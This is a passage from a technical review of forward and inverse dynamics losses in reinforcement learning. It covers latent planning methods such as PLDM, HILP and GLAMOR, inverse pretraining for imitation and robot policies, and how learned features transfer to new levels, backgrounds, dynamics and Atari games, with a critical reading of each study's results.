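| 6 (start) | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 2.83 |
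| 3 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 |

With a horizon of four steps or fewer, the robot stays put because no tile within reach is closer to the goal in latent space than the starting tile. With a horizon of five, it can plan a path to a closer tile past the bend, so it starts moving. If the latent distance equalled the number of steps to the goal, a horizon of one would be enough.

Neither the forward nor the inverse prediction loss ensures that latent distances reflect the number of steps between states. If an encoder's forward loss is zero, multiplying all its latent states by an invertible matrix leaves the loss at zero, because the forward model can undo the multiplication, make its prediction and reapply the matrix. The inverse model can also undo the multiplication. But the matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, changing which states are closest to the goal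 in latent space. HILP, the zero-shot method, directly trains its latent distances to reflect step counts.

Planning can also fail because the search is poor. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (2026) starts the search from actions that an inverse model proposes. This raised average success from 61.5% to 73.0%, even though the inverse model predicted actions poorly, with a negative $R^2$ on all four tasks. Replanning five times as often, with the same planning budget, lowered success to 40.5% for the standard search and 54.5% for the new one.

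### PLDM: its losses and its rivals

PLDM, the planner that LeWorldModel was compared with, comes from Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. Its training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{fwd}} + \alpha L_{\text{var}} + \beta L_{\text{cov}} + \lambda L_{\text{time-var}} + \delta L_{\text{time-sim}} + \omega L_{\text{inv}}$$

The forward loss covers predictions up to 16 steps ahead, and the inverse loss is the squared error of the predicted action. The variance and covariance penalties are computed across a batch, as described earlier. The time-variance term also requires each feature to vary within an episode, so the encoder can't fill its features with details of a fixed background. The time-similarity term penalises the squared distance between successive latent states.

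This last term provides half of what a planner needs. If no step moves the latent state by more than $c$, two states $n$ steps apart are at most $nc$ apart in latent space. But states that are close in latent space can still be many steps apart, like the two ends of the U.

PLDM's planning cost adds up the distances to the goal over all the predicted states instead of using only the last one. This favours plans that arrive early, but it also penalises detours at every step. In the U, the distances over five steps add up to 10.0 if the robot stays put and 10.3 if it sets off, so it needs a horizon of six steps instead of five.

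Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with HILP and with four goal-conditioned methods, which train a policy that takes the goal as an input. GCBC imitates recorded actions that led to a given state. GCIQL and HIQL learn value functions for reaching goals, and HIQL also selects intermediate goals. CRL uses contrastive learning to estimate which states tend to follow which. All six methods learned from recordings without rewards.

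The first test, Two-Rooms, uses 64 × 64 pixel images of a dot in two rooms separated by a wall with a door. The dot starts at a random position and has 200 steps to reach a random position in the other room. The wall and door never move, so only the start and goal positions are new. The table gives success rates after training on 3 million transitions, first for ordinary recordings and then for recordings in which the dot never goes through the door.

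| Success (%) | Ordinary recordings | No door crossings |
|---|---|---|
| GCBC | 86.0 | 8.4 |
| CRL | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCIQL | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| HIQL | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PLDM | 79.6 | 34.4 |

Of the six methods, PLDM did worst with ordinary recordings. Sobal and colleagues suggest that good trajectories help a method that learns a policy more than one that learns only dynamics. With no door crossings in the recordings, the goal-conditioned methods mostly failed because they had never trained on a goal in the other room. PLDM did somewhat better, but only HILP was unaffected.

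### Poorer data, a new task and new mazes

The ranking changed as the data got worse. With only a few thousand transitions, PLDM still reached almost 50% success, more than any other method, while HILP needed more data than the goal-conditioned methods. Sobal and colleagues also cut the episodes from 91 steps to 16, so none showed a complete example of the longest routes, which take about 90 steps. The goal-conditioned methods then failed, while PLDM and HILP did better. These two were also the most robust when the dot moved in a completely random direction at each step and so rarely got far from its starting point. Random movement gives few examples of reaching a distant goal, but it is enough for learning what each action does.

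Tuning may have given PLDM an advantage in these tests. Sobal and colleagues adjusted its learning rate and loss weights for most of the Two-Rooms datasets, with the inverse-dynamics loss weight ranging from 0.5 to 2.0, but used a single set of settings for each competing method.

Sobal and colleagues also tested a new task, a chase in the same two rooms. A second agent pursued the dot by the shortest path, and the dot had to stay out of reach for 100 steps. PLDM's planner took the pursuer's position as its goal and maximised the latent distance to it instead of minimising it, with no further training. PLDM escaped more often than HILP, which they adapted by reversing its direction of movement in latent space. The goal-conditioned policies can't do this task because they can only approach a state. The rooms and the dot's dynamics hadn't changed, so the test isolates the change in reward fairly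 well, though the new reward used the same latent distance as the old one.

The third set of tests changed the layout. Each maze was a 4 × 4 grid of open cells and walls, and the agent was a point mass with momentum. The training data came from random actions in 5, 10, 20 or 40 mazes, always totalling a million transitions. The test mazes had new layouts, and the start and goal were at least three cells apart. On a single fixed maze, all six methods reached at least 97%. On new mazes, PLDM did best and generalised even from five training layouts, while the other methods failed. The other methods also did worse as the test mazes became less like the training mazes.

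A goal-conditioned policy has to work out a whole route from the picture of a new maze, whereas PLDM's forward model only has to predict what happens near the agent, and the search then puts the route together. The network design probably helped too, because in the mazes PLDM's encoder and forward model were both convolutional and kept the features arranged as a map, so the same local rule applied everywhere in the picture. The test compares whole agents, so it is good evidence that the learned dynamics transferred but doesn't show which loss was responsible.

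Planning is slow, however. PLDM took 13.4 seconds to run one Two-Rooms episode, while GCIQL took 0.12 seconds. All the tests involved moving a point around a flat map, and Sobal and colleagues say it's unclear whether the findings carry over to physical robots.

### Planning without the inverse loss

Terver, Balestriero and colleagues (2026), in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, tested a close relative of PLDM on a version of Two-Rooms with randomly placed walls. Removing the inverse loss lowered the success rate from 97% to 1%. Removing either the variance or the covariance penalty lowered it by about 50 percentage points, and removing the time-similarity term lowered it by about 35.

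The inverse loss mattered so much because of the random walls. As with the fixed backgrounds discussed earlier, the encoder can satisfy the other losses by representing the walls and ignoring the dot.

Besides its inverse loss, PLDM has a time-variance term to guard against fixed backgrounds. The model of Terver and colleagues lacks this term, so PLDM might lose less if its inverse loss were removed. In Two-Rooms with a fixed wall, the background can't supply any of the variance.

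*Planning from Pixels in Environments with Combinatorially Hard Search Spaces* (2021) reports a similar dependence in a different design. Its planner had a separate loss to prevent collapse, but without an inverse model trained alongside it, the forward model never became accurate, even after further tuning. The paper suggests that the inverse model makes prediction easier by giving the latent space a regular structure.

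Terver and colleagues also compared the two planning costs. Summing the distances over the whole path gave a success rate 8 percentage points higher than using the final distance alone, even though the best route in their task first leads away from the goal. The horizon was presumably long enough for the detour to reduce the summed distance.

### GLAMOR: scoring plans with an inverse model

A planner does not need latent distance if it scores each plan by its probability of reaching the goal. GLAMOR, the method in *Planning from Pixels Using Inverse Dynamics Models* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2020), estimates this probability from an inverse model that predicts a whole sequence of actions from the current state and the goal.

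For a sequence of actions $\mathbf a$ from state $s$ and a goal $g$ at the end of it, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(g|s,\mathbf a) = p(g|s)\,\frac{p(\mathbf a|s,g)}{p(\mathbf a|s)}$$

The factor $p(g|s)$ doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so GLAMOR ranks plans by the fraction, multiplied by a discount that favours short plans. The fraction's numerator is the inverse model, and its denominator is the action prior, a second network that predicts what the agent tends to do from $s$ regardless of the goal.

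Dividing by the prior corrects for how often the agent took each action. Suppose the agent took action A 90% of the time and reached the goal in 20% of those cases, while action B, taken 10% of the time, always worked. A accounts for 64% of the successes, so an agent that imitates its successes would mostly choose A. Dividing by the prior gives $0.64/0.9 = 0.71$ for A and $0.36/0.1 = 3.6$ for B, a ratio of five in favour of B, which matches the ratio of their true success rates.

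As it learns, GLAMOR repeatedly samples a goal, plans a sequence of actions to reach it, follows the plan with occasional random actions, and stores the resulting episode. For each state in an episode, training treats every later state as a goal that the intervening actions reached. The agent does not adjust its plan in response to what it observes along the way. If it did, its later actions would depend on whether a lucky event had occurred, and the model might learn to treat those actions as the event's cause.

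Paster and colleagues compared GLAMOR with two goal-conditioned agents after 500,000 steps. DISCERN learns action values for reaching goals, and GCSL imitates its own successes without a prior. Each goal was a single image. The table shows averages of the published success rates.

| Average goals reached (%) | GLAMOR | GCSL | DISCERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Atari games | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| 7 control tasks | 45 | 17 | 5 |

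GLAMOR's advantage on Atari is modest, and GCSL did better on four of the games, including Montezuma's Revenge (30% against 13%). GLAMOR's lead on the control tasks comes mostly from two of them: balancing a pole on a cart (97% against 9%) and swinging a pendulum (83% against 14%). No method reached any goals on the hardest task, which involves a robot manipulator.

The game or robot stayed the same throughout, so only the goal could be new, and the agent had practised on sampled goals while collecting its data. The method also assumes that the training policy has some chance of reaching every goal. However, the training data need not come from the agent's own plans, since Paster and colleagues report that GLAMOR still worked well when all the training actions were random.

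GLAMOR's experiments don't isolate the encoder, because its planner reuses the whole inverse model. PLDM, by contrast, uses its inverse model only during training, to shape the features.

### Learning a new task from a few demonstrations

Training a new policy on frozen features tests the encoder more directly. Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna (2023), in *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation*, did this with demonstrations instead of reward. They pretrained encoders on up to 10,000 simulated expert demonstrations of many tasks, not labelled by task. They then froze each encoder and trained a small policy on its features, usually with two to ten demonstrations of one task.

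The experiments compared inverse prediction with four other objectives, using the same encoder architecture. Behaviour cloning predicts the expert's action from the current image alone. Explicit forward prediction reconstructs the next image, while implicit forward prediction uses a contrastive loss. Static contrastive learning matches two altered copies of the same image, without using the dynamics.

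The datasets differed in what was new. In a navigation task and a pick-and-place task, only the goal position was new. In a simulated kitchen, the new task was a sequence of subtasks absent from pretraining. In the door dataset, the encoder was pretrained on data of a robot opening, closing and unlocking doors, and the policy then had to lock one. Two splits of Meta-World, a collection of manipulation tasks, each used 45 tasks for pretraining and held out the other five.

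On average across the six datasets, inverse pretraining was the only objective that consistently beat a policy trained from scratch on augmented images. Its advantage was largest with the fewest demonstrations. Inverse pretraining also improved more than the other objectives as the pretraining data grew.

Inverse features transferred well to new goal positions and starting conditions, but the evidence that they transfer to new kinds of manipulation is weak. They did best in navigation and the kitchen, and slightly best in pick-and-place. On the held-out door and Meta-World tasks, no objective did much better than training from scratch. Performance rose sharply when Brandfonbrener and colleagues added recordings of those tasks to the pretraining data, so that only the starting conditions were new. Inverse features then matched a policy that received the simulator's true state across the four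 datasets with a fixed list of tasks.

The evidence on why the forward features did worse is mixed. A network trained to predict the true state from them fitted its training data about as well as one using inverse features, but did much worse on new data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that forward features keep too much irrelevant detail. But the small policies also fitted the demonstrated actions poorly from forward features, which the researchers interpret as aliasing. The information may have been present but too hard for a small network to extract.

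These results are consistent with the fruit-catching experiments, even though forward features did best there and inverse features left out the fruit. The fruit moved on its own and determined the right action, whereas almost everything relevant here was the robot itself or something it moved. Extending the inverse model to longer gaps made little difference, probably because these scenes had no independent noise to remove.

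### How the hidden task confounds behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning did much worse than inverse prediction when the expert's task couldn't be inferred from the image, as in navigation, pick-and-place and the kitchen. The gap mostly disappeared in the other three datasets, where the task was apparent from the scene. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute this to confounding, because the hidden task influences the action but isn't part of the encoder's input.

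Suppose half the experts in the five-tile corridor walk from the right end to the left and the other half walk the opposite way. Both moves are then equally common on each of the three middle tiles. Behaviour cloning can do no better than a 50:50 guess on these tiles, so it does not train the encoder to distinguish them. An inverse model also receives the next image, which shows which way the expert went, so the hidden goal no longer matters. The model needs to tell the three tiles apart to identify each move.

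In their formal example, the state is a point on a sphere, and each expert's action is the state turned by that expert's own random rotation. Averaged over experts, every action is equally likely in every state, so a constant encoder is optimal for behaviour cloning even with unlimited data, although it is useless for imitating any single expert.

To show that inverse prediction avoids this, they assume that the true state follows linear dynamics:

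$$s' = As + Ba + \epsilon \qquad a = B^+(s' - As - \epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ is noise and $B^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $B$, which undoes the effect of $B$ on the action. The task doesn't appear in the second equation. The action is a linear function of the two states plus noise, so an encoder that records the true state lets a simple inverse model predict the action well. They argue that least-squares regression will therefore recover this encoder, up to a linear transformation.

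That last step holds in the sphere example, where the action has as many dimensions as the state, but it can fail when the action has fewer, as their general model allows. The two-coordinate system that Toso and colleagues analysed has linear dynamics and a one-dimensional action, and an encoder that records only the stable coordinate predicts that action perfectly. The argument about confounding still holds, because it only requires that the next state reveal the action, but the claim that inverse prediction recovers the whole state needs further conditions.

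They argue that forward prediction did poorly because of the decoder. If an image consists of $x$ and a complicated function $f(x)$, an encoder can copy $x$, but a model that reconstructs the image also has to learn $f$. This argument applies to explicit forward prediction, but it doesn't explain why the contrastive version, which has no decoder, also did poorly.

In *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Schwarzer and colleagues pretrain an Atari encoder on latent forward prediction, inverse prediction and goal-conditioned learning, then fine-tune it on the game's reward. Their method, SGI, uses the same game in both stages, so it tests whether features learned without reward speed up later learning from reward, but not whether they suit a new game.

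### Pretraining a robot policy on play

Inverse pretraining can also use recordings of movement with no goal. *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such models usually learn from human demonstrations labelled with instructions, which are expensive to collect.

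TAP trains a network in two stages. In the first, the network receives two successive images and predicts the movement between them. In the second, a written instruction replaces the second image, and the network learns to imitate labelled demonstrations. The second stage reuses both the visual features and the part of the network that outputs actions, so any gain reflects transfer of part of the policy as well as the features.

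In simulation, the first stage used 20,000 recordings of unrelated tasks and the second used 5,000 demonstrations. The next table compares TAP with the same network trained only on the demonstrations.

| Success (%) | Grasp, without pretraining | Grasp, TAP | Whole task, without pretraining | Whole task, TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on cloth | 41.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 58.3 |
| Carrot on plate | 48.0 | 50.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
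| Stack blocks | 37.5 | 58.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Aubergine in basket | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Average | 31.8 | 45.8 | 14.5 | 20.8 |

The headline gain of 10 percentage points is the average of the grasping and whole-task gains. Whole-task success rose by only 6 points, nearly all of it from the spoon task, and each figure comes from a few dozen trials. With 8,000 pretraining recordings instead of 20,000, whole-task success was 12.5%, slightly lower than without pretraining. Pretraining more clearly improved grasping, which many tasks share.

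The first stage, inverse pretraining, did not include the test tasks, but the policy was then trained on demonstrations of all of them. These results therefore show that inverse pretraining helps a policy learn more from demonstrations. They do not show that a robot can do a task for which it has had no demonstrations.

On a real robot arm, the first stage used 30 hours of random play. The arm moved between safe positions, and a rule lowered it towards the table if it stayed too high for too long, so that it would touch objects. People occasionally shuffled or swapped the objects. The second stage used 200 demonstrations per task. NORA, the comparison model, had first been trained on about a million labelled demonstrations from many robots.

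| Success (%) | Carrot: no pretraining | Carrot: TAP | Carrot: NORA | Pumpkin: no pretraining | Pumpkin: TAP | Pumpkin: NORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 20 | 40 | 65 | 55 | 75 | 85 |
| Changed starting state | 20 | 30 | 65 | 45 | 75 | 80 |
| Unfamiliar objects nearby | 5 | 30 | 40 | 5 | 65 | 60 |
| New table surface | 0 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 65 | 55 |
| Moved camera | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

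The tasks were to put a carrot on a plate and to push a pumpkin to the left. Only the starting state or the surroundings changed between training and testing, while the goal and the target object stayed the same. TAP beat the network without pretraining in every condition, and it beat NORA when the table surface or the camera changed.

It's less certain that the inverse loss itself caused the robustness. The unpretrained network was trained only on the 200 demonstrations, whereas TAP was also trained on 30 hours of the same robot touching a changing set of objects. The main comparisons don't include another objective trained on the same play data, such as forward prediction, so the extra data could account for much of the robustness.

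About a quarter of the remaining failures were physical errors, such as a slipping gripper. In the other three quarters, the robot often moved well but towards the wrong object, for instance picking up a nearby fruit instead of the carrot. These failures suggest that pretraining on random play can teach a network how to grasp, but that the network has to learn from the demonstrations which object to grasp.

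## New levels, appearances and dynamics

Most of the tests so far gave the agent a new goal in a familiar world. When the level, the scene's appearance or the physics changes, the encoder can fail even if the goal stays the same, because the new images may produce features unlike any the policy has learned to use. The forward model's predictions may also be wrong, as on the slippery floor in the corridor.

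### Curiosity on new levels

Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with ICM's curiosity as its only reward, then tested it on the next two levels. The table gives the average distance it covered and, for comparison, the average for agents trained only on the new level.

| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, then no further training | 31.9 | 319.3 |
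| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 97.5 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 399.7 | 11.8 |
| New level only, 3.5 million (level 2) or 5 million (level 3) | 455.5 | 42.2 |

The unchanged policy hardly moved on level 2 but did well on level 3, which has different structures and enemies. Pathak and colleagues attribute the difference to appearance, since levels 1 and 3 are set in daylight and level 2 at night. Fine-tuning with curiosity solved the problem on level 2. On level 3, the agent reached an obstacle it couldn't pass. It already knew everything before the obstacle, so the curiosity reward fell almost to zero and fine-tuning slowly degraded the policy.

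The result on level 3 is strong evidence of transfer, because even 5 million iterations of training on that level produced a much shorter distance. The evidence from level 2 is weaker. The fine-tuned agent had trained for 3 million iterations in total, and its lead over the agent trained for 3.5 million iterations on level 2 is well within the standard errors, which are above 30 for both.

In a second experiment, the agent explored one Doom maze map out of curiosity alone, then trained on another with a different layout and new textures, where the only external reward was at a goal 350 steps away. It learned faster and earned more reward than an ICM agent trained only on the second map. An agent with pixel-based curiosity failed to transfer, but this is weak evidence about transfer because such agents never solved the second map even when trained on it from the start.

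Because the policy had its own encoder, these experiments show transfer of exploratory behaviour and only indirectly of ICM's features.

### Learned features against random ones

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* compares four kinds of features for computing the same sort of curiosity reward: raw pixels, the outputs of an untrained random network, the features of a variational autoencoder, and features trained with an inverse loss. The policy again had a separate network. The agents received no game reward and no signal that an episode had ended, and the game score was only used for evaluation.

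On eight Atari games and Mario, pixels worked badly throughout, and the autoencoder's features did no better than the random or inverse features. Only random and inverse features were compared on all 48 Atari games. Agents with inverse features scored higher than an agent acting at random in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse features beat random features in 55% of the games, or about 26. If the two were equally good, inverse features would win at least that many games about a third of the time.

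In familiar games, learning the features brought little or no advantage over random ones. The study suggests that this is because random features never change, which gives the forward model a stable target, and because Atari images are simple enough for a random network to preserve most of what matters.

The difference was clearer on new Mario levels. Agents explored level 1-1, then continued training with curiosity on level 1-2 or 1-3. On 1-2, which has similar colours, earlier training helped with both kinds of features. On 1-3, where the colours change from day to night, it helped only with inverse features, and by less than on 1-2. Pathak and colleagues describe level 2 as the dark one, so the two papers' level numbers may not match. The comparison covers only one pair of levels, with three runs per method. The study presents the results only as learning curves and calls for tests in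 many more environments.

The study also tested a known weakness of curiosity in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and received an external reward only for reaching the goal. It never got there without curiosity, but usually learned to get there every time with it. The experimenters then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. The forward model can't predict the next channel, so the agent could earn curiosity rewards indefinitely by changing channels.

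The television drastically slowed learning with both inverse and random features, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The channel depends on the agent's actions, unlike the white noise that ICM handled in Doom, so the inverse loss trains the encoder to encode the channel, as with the wall screen in the corridor.

### Altered physics and a reversed reward

In Zhang and colleagues' transfer tests, the policy takes the learned features as input. As in their ablations, they trained an encoder with forward, inverse and decoder losses on data from a random policy. They then changed the reward, the dynamics or both for two of the simulated robots.

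To change the reward, they reversed its sign, so a robot previously rewarded for moving forwards was now rewarded for moving backwards. They kept the encoder frozen and trained a new policy on its features. To change the dynamics, they made the robots' bodies denser and increased the damping in their joints. They kept the encoder and decoder and retrained the forward and inverse models, but do not say whether they also trained the policy on the altered robot. The policy didn't use the forward model in these tests, so retraining that model alone could not have affected the score.

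The baseline was A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, either trained from scratch or fine-tuned from the original task. In this table, the signs of the reversed rewards are flipped, so higher is always better.

| Robot and change | Frozen encoder | A3C, fine-tuned | A3C, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, reward | 86.3 | −0.6 | 4.6 |
| Swimmer, dynamics | 66.9 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
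| Swimmer, both | 65 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Ant, reward | 908 | 11.8 | −2.2 |
| Ant, dynamics | 793 | 50 | 35.2 |
| Ant, both | 366 | 50.8 | 3.5 |

The frozen features remained usable after each change. With the new dynamics, the score on Swimmer was almost the same as the 68 on the original task. However, A3C was already far behind on Ant before the changes, at 24.3 against 508, so much of the gap in the table isn't specific to transfer. The tests also didn't compare these features with other frozen features, such as an autoencoder's, so they don't show that the forward and inverse losses were responsible.

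The reversed reward is also a less natural goal than "move backwards". The original reward penalises large actions and adds a bonus for survival. Reversing it rewards large actions, so part of the high score on Ant may come from vigorous movement in no particular direction.

A maze experiment also tested the forward model. Zhang and colleagues kept the encoder and forward model fixed while a new policy learned to reach a goal, using the forward model to search three steps ahead. In one task, the goal was in a different room from the goals in the pretraining data. The agent learned both this task and an easier one much faster than A3C did. They then changed the dynamics modestly by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. Planning with the same forward model still sped up learning, although the model had trained only on moves that always succeeded.

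### Unfamiliar backgrounds

Data augmentation trains the encoder to treat a scene with a new background as the same scene, which none of these losses does directly. It randomly alters the training images without changing the robot's situation. Two related methods combine augmentation with forward and inverse losses.

The first is Self-Predictive Dynamics (SPD), which Kim, Ha and Kim (2025), in *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe in a paper that first appeared at a conference in 2022. SPD makes two versions of every image. The weak version shifts the image by a few pixels. The strong version also changes its appearance, for example by removing or distorting the colours. If $z^w$ and $z^s$ are the latent states of the two versions, the inverse loss is

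$$L_{\text{inv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|g(z^w_t, z^s_{t+1}) - a_t\|^2 + \|g(z^s_t, z^w_{t+1}) - a_t\|^2\right)$$

The inverse model therefore always compares a weakly altered image with a strongly altered one. Colours differ between the two for reasons unrelated to the action, so they are a poor clue to it. The forward model predicts the next latent state of each version, using the action that the inverse model inferred instead of the recorded one. A third loss uses a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish $z^w$ from $z^s$, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. All these losses train the encoder alongside the policy.

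Kim, Ha and Kim tested SPD on nine control tasks with either coloured circles or driving videos moving in the background. The next table shows averages of the published returns, out of a maximum of about 1,000, and its middle column measures generalisation.

| Method | Trained and tested on circles | Trained on circles, tested on video | Trained and tested on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no augmentation | 191 | 103 | 146 |
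| DrQ, weak augmentation | 297 | 255 | 159 |
| CURL, contrastive loss on single images | 574 | 436 | 293 |
| SODA, matches altered and original images | 473 | 405 | 123 |
| PAD, inverse loss | 414 | 407 | 217 |
| SPD | 669 | 598 | 665 |

On the unfamiliar videos, SPD had the highest return on eight of the nine tasks. CURL was slightly ahead on the ninth, although the paper describes SPD as best on all nine. Four of the other five methods did better on the videos after training with circles than after training with videos. For those methods, the videos seem to have interfered more with learning than with using what the agent had learned.

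The ablations isolate the contribution of the dynamics losses, but not that of augmentation. Generalisation was worst with both kinds of augmentation and the discriminator but no dynamics losses. Adding the inverse loss improved it greatly, and adding the forward loss as well gave the best result. Part of the inverse loss's benefit may have come from counteracting the discriminator, since an encoder can make the two versions indistinguishable by discarding information about the robot.

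The ablations don't test the dynamics losses without strong augmentation, so they don't show whether those losses would generalise by themselves. Randomly picking one of four strong augmentations for each batch worked better than always using the same one, and the most effective single augmentation was passing the image through a random convolutional layer.

SPD also learned fastest in CARLA, a driving simulator in which the weather and lighting change during and between episodes, although SODA's final performance was close. Kim, Ha and Kim measured the distance between latent states for views of the same place in different conditions. On the motorway, SODA's average distance was 1.74 times SPD's, and PAD's was 1.83 times SPD's. A small distance is a good sign only if the agent also drives well, because a collapsed encoder, which maps every view to the same state, would have a distance of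 zero.

### Augmentation in a world model

The second method, Dr. G, applies similar ideas to the image-reconstructing agent Dreamer. Ha, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Dream to Generalize*, first published at a conference in 2023, replace the reconstruction with three other losses:

- A contrastive loss matches the latent states of two versions of the same image. One version is slightly shifted, and the other is blended with a random photograph.
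- A second contrastive loss matches the latent state that the forward model predicts with the one the encoder produces from the blended image.
- An inverse loss predicts the action from two successive latent states that the forward model produced.

As in Dreamer, the model also learns to predict reward, and the policy learns from sequences that the model generates. Training used plain backgrounds, and the tests added background videos. In the hard setting, the videos were more varied and the usual backdrop was missing. The table averages the published returns over six control tasks.

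| Method | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 116 | 77 |
| Dreamer | 60 | 52 |
| PAD | 360 | 59 |
| SODA | 493 | 244 |
| Dr. G | 560 | 509 |

Dr. G's advantage was greatest on the hard videos, where it led on every task. On the easy videos, SODA was better at two of the six tasks, catching a ball in a cup and swinging a pole upright. On mildly altered scenes in Robosuite, a robot-arm simulator, Dr. G scored 11% to 18% higher than SODA on three tasks but lower on a fourth, fitting nuts onto pegs.

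The comparison with Dreamer doesn't isolate the effect of the losses, because Dreamer trained without the blended photographs. The photographs also make the test easier than it sounds. The agent had never seen the test videos, but it had trained on images mixed with many other natural scenes.

Ha and colleagues removed the losses one at a time while keeping the augmentation. Performance on the new backgrounds dropped considerably without the inverse loss, so this loss gave a benefit beyond that of the augmentation. Performance was very poor without the forward model's contrastive loss, but this is weaker evidence about generalisation, because Dr. G has no reconstruction loss and its world model then has little left to learn from.

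### Training on after deployment

Both sets of results include PAD, which Hansen and colleagues introduced in 2020. PAD trains its encoder with an inverse loss alongside the policy, then keeps updating the encoder with that loss in the new environment. This needs no reward because the agent knows which actions it took and can check the inverse model's predictions against them. If the walls of the corridor change colour, PAD can use the errors in predicting "left" and "right" to adjust the encoder to the new colours.

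The inverse loss does not ensure that the policy can use the adjusted features. An encoder that swaps or rescales features can predict the action just as well, but the policy was trained only on the original features. Adaptation also takes time in the new environment, whereas SPD and Dr. G work there without updates.

PAD's results differ sharply between the two papers. When Kim, Ha and Kim replaced the circles with videos, PAD's average return fell by 2%, from 414 to 407, the smallest loss of the six methods. On Dr. G's hard videos it averaged 59, less than SAC with neither augmentation nor adaptation. One possible reason is that training with moving circles had already taught the first PAD agents to ignore the background. Neither comparison includes a version of PAD with the updates switched off, so adaptation may have done little to keep the loss small in the first case.

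### From fifty games to fifteen new ones

A new game changes the layout, appearance, dynamics and goal at once. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well pretrained features handle such a change. They trained the same large image network with each of about a dozen objectives on 10 million transitions from 50 Atari games, 200,000 per game. The data came from the first fifth of other agents' training and included both poor and competent play. Every objective used the same augmentation.

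There were three groups of test games:

- The same 50 games.
- Ten "near" games of familiar types, such as shooting or chasing, with new graphics and scoring. Pong is one of these.
- Five "far" games with unfamiliar rules. In these the player solves arithmetic problems, fires a human cannonball, stacks coloured tiles, plays Othello or surrounds an opponent.

Kim and colleagues froze the main network and trained new final layers separately for each game. This tests only whether the features transfer, since no part of an earlier policy remains. They trained the new layers either by imitation on 50,000 frames of expert play or by reinforcement learning over 50,000 steps.

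In the table, 0 is the score of a random agent and 100 is the score of a trained reference agent. Each number is the average of the middle half of the scores, which limits the effect of extreme results. The far games use a different reference agent, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Pretraining objective | Imitation: same | Imitation: near | Imitation: far | RL: same | RL: near | RL: far |
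|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random network) | −1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Matching nearby frames, no actions (ATC) | 14 | 16 | 54 | 7 | 13 | 8 |
| Latent forward prediction (SPR) | 27 | 16 | 40 | 16 | 17 | 7 |
| Inverse prediction | 26 | 22 | 53 | 11 | 13 | 16 |
| Behaviour cloning | 21 | 23 | 44 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| Action values from reward (CQL) | 33 | 20 | 39 | 19 | 18 | 7 |

Unlike the original, the version of SPR used here has a contrastive loss and doesn't use reward. Learning from reward gave the best features for the original games but not for the far games. Kim and colleagues conclude that objectives based on images or video alone generalise to all kinds of new games, while objectives that use actions or rewards help mainly in similar games.

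That conclusion rests on averages over categories of objectives, and it doesn't fit inverse prediction. Kim and colleagues put inverse prediction in the same category as SPR and behaviour cloning because all three use recorded actions. But inverse prediction transferred better than SPR, the other dynamics objective, to the far games, where the rules were new. Inverse prediction ranked second of 11 objectives with imitation, almost level with ATC, and first with reinforcement learning. SPR ranked eighth with imitation and joint seventh with reinforcement learning.

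One more game could easily change the ranking in the far games, however. In Othello, even the random network scored above the reference agent, and in Klax, a tile-stacking game, no method scored above about 3% of the reference. Averaging over the middle half of the scores removes most of these results, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the other three games. With imitation, inverse features did better than ATC in the arithmetic game and Surround, but much worse in the cannonball game.

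The choice between imitation and reinforcement learning also affected the ranking more in new games. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85 in the original games but 0.61 in the near games and 0.63 in the far ones. The pattern of results changed little when Kim and colleagues only switched 21 of the original games to another mode, which altered details such as the colours and shapes of objects.

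Kim and colleagues also varied the pretraining data, replacing the mixed recordings with more skilled play for four of the objectives. For behaviour cloning, the imitation score rose from 21 to 24 in the original games but fell from 44 to 33 in the far ones. For a version of CQL, it rose from 32 to 34 in the original games and fell from 49 to 38 in the far ones. They suggest that skilled play is repetitive and shows the encoder fewer kinds of situation. They did not run this test on inverse prediction or SPR. An inverse model might also do worse, because predictable actions leave its encoder less to learn.
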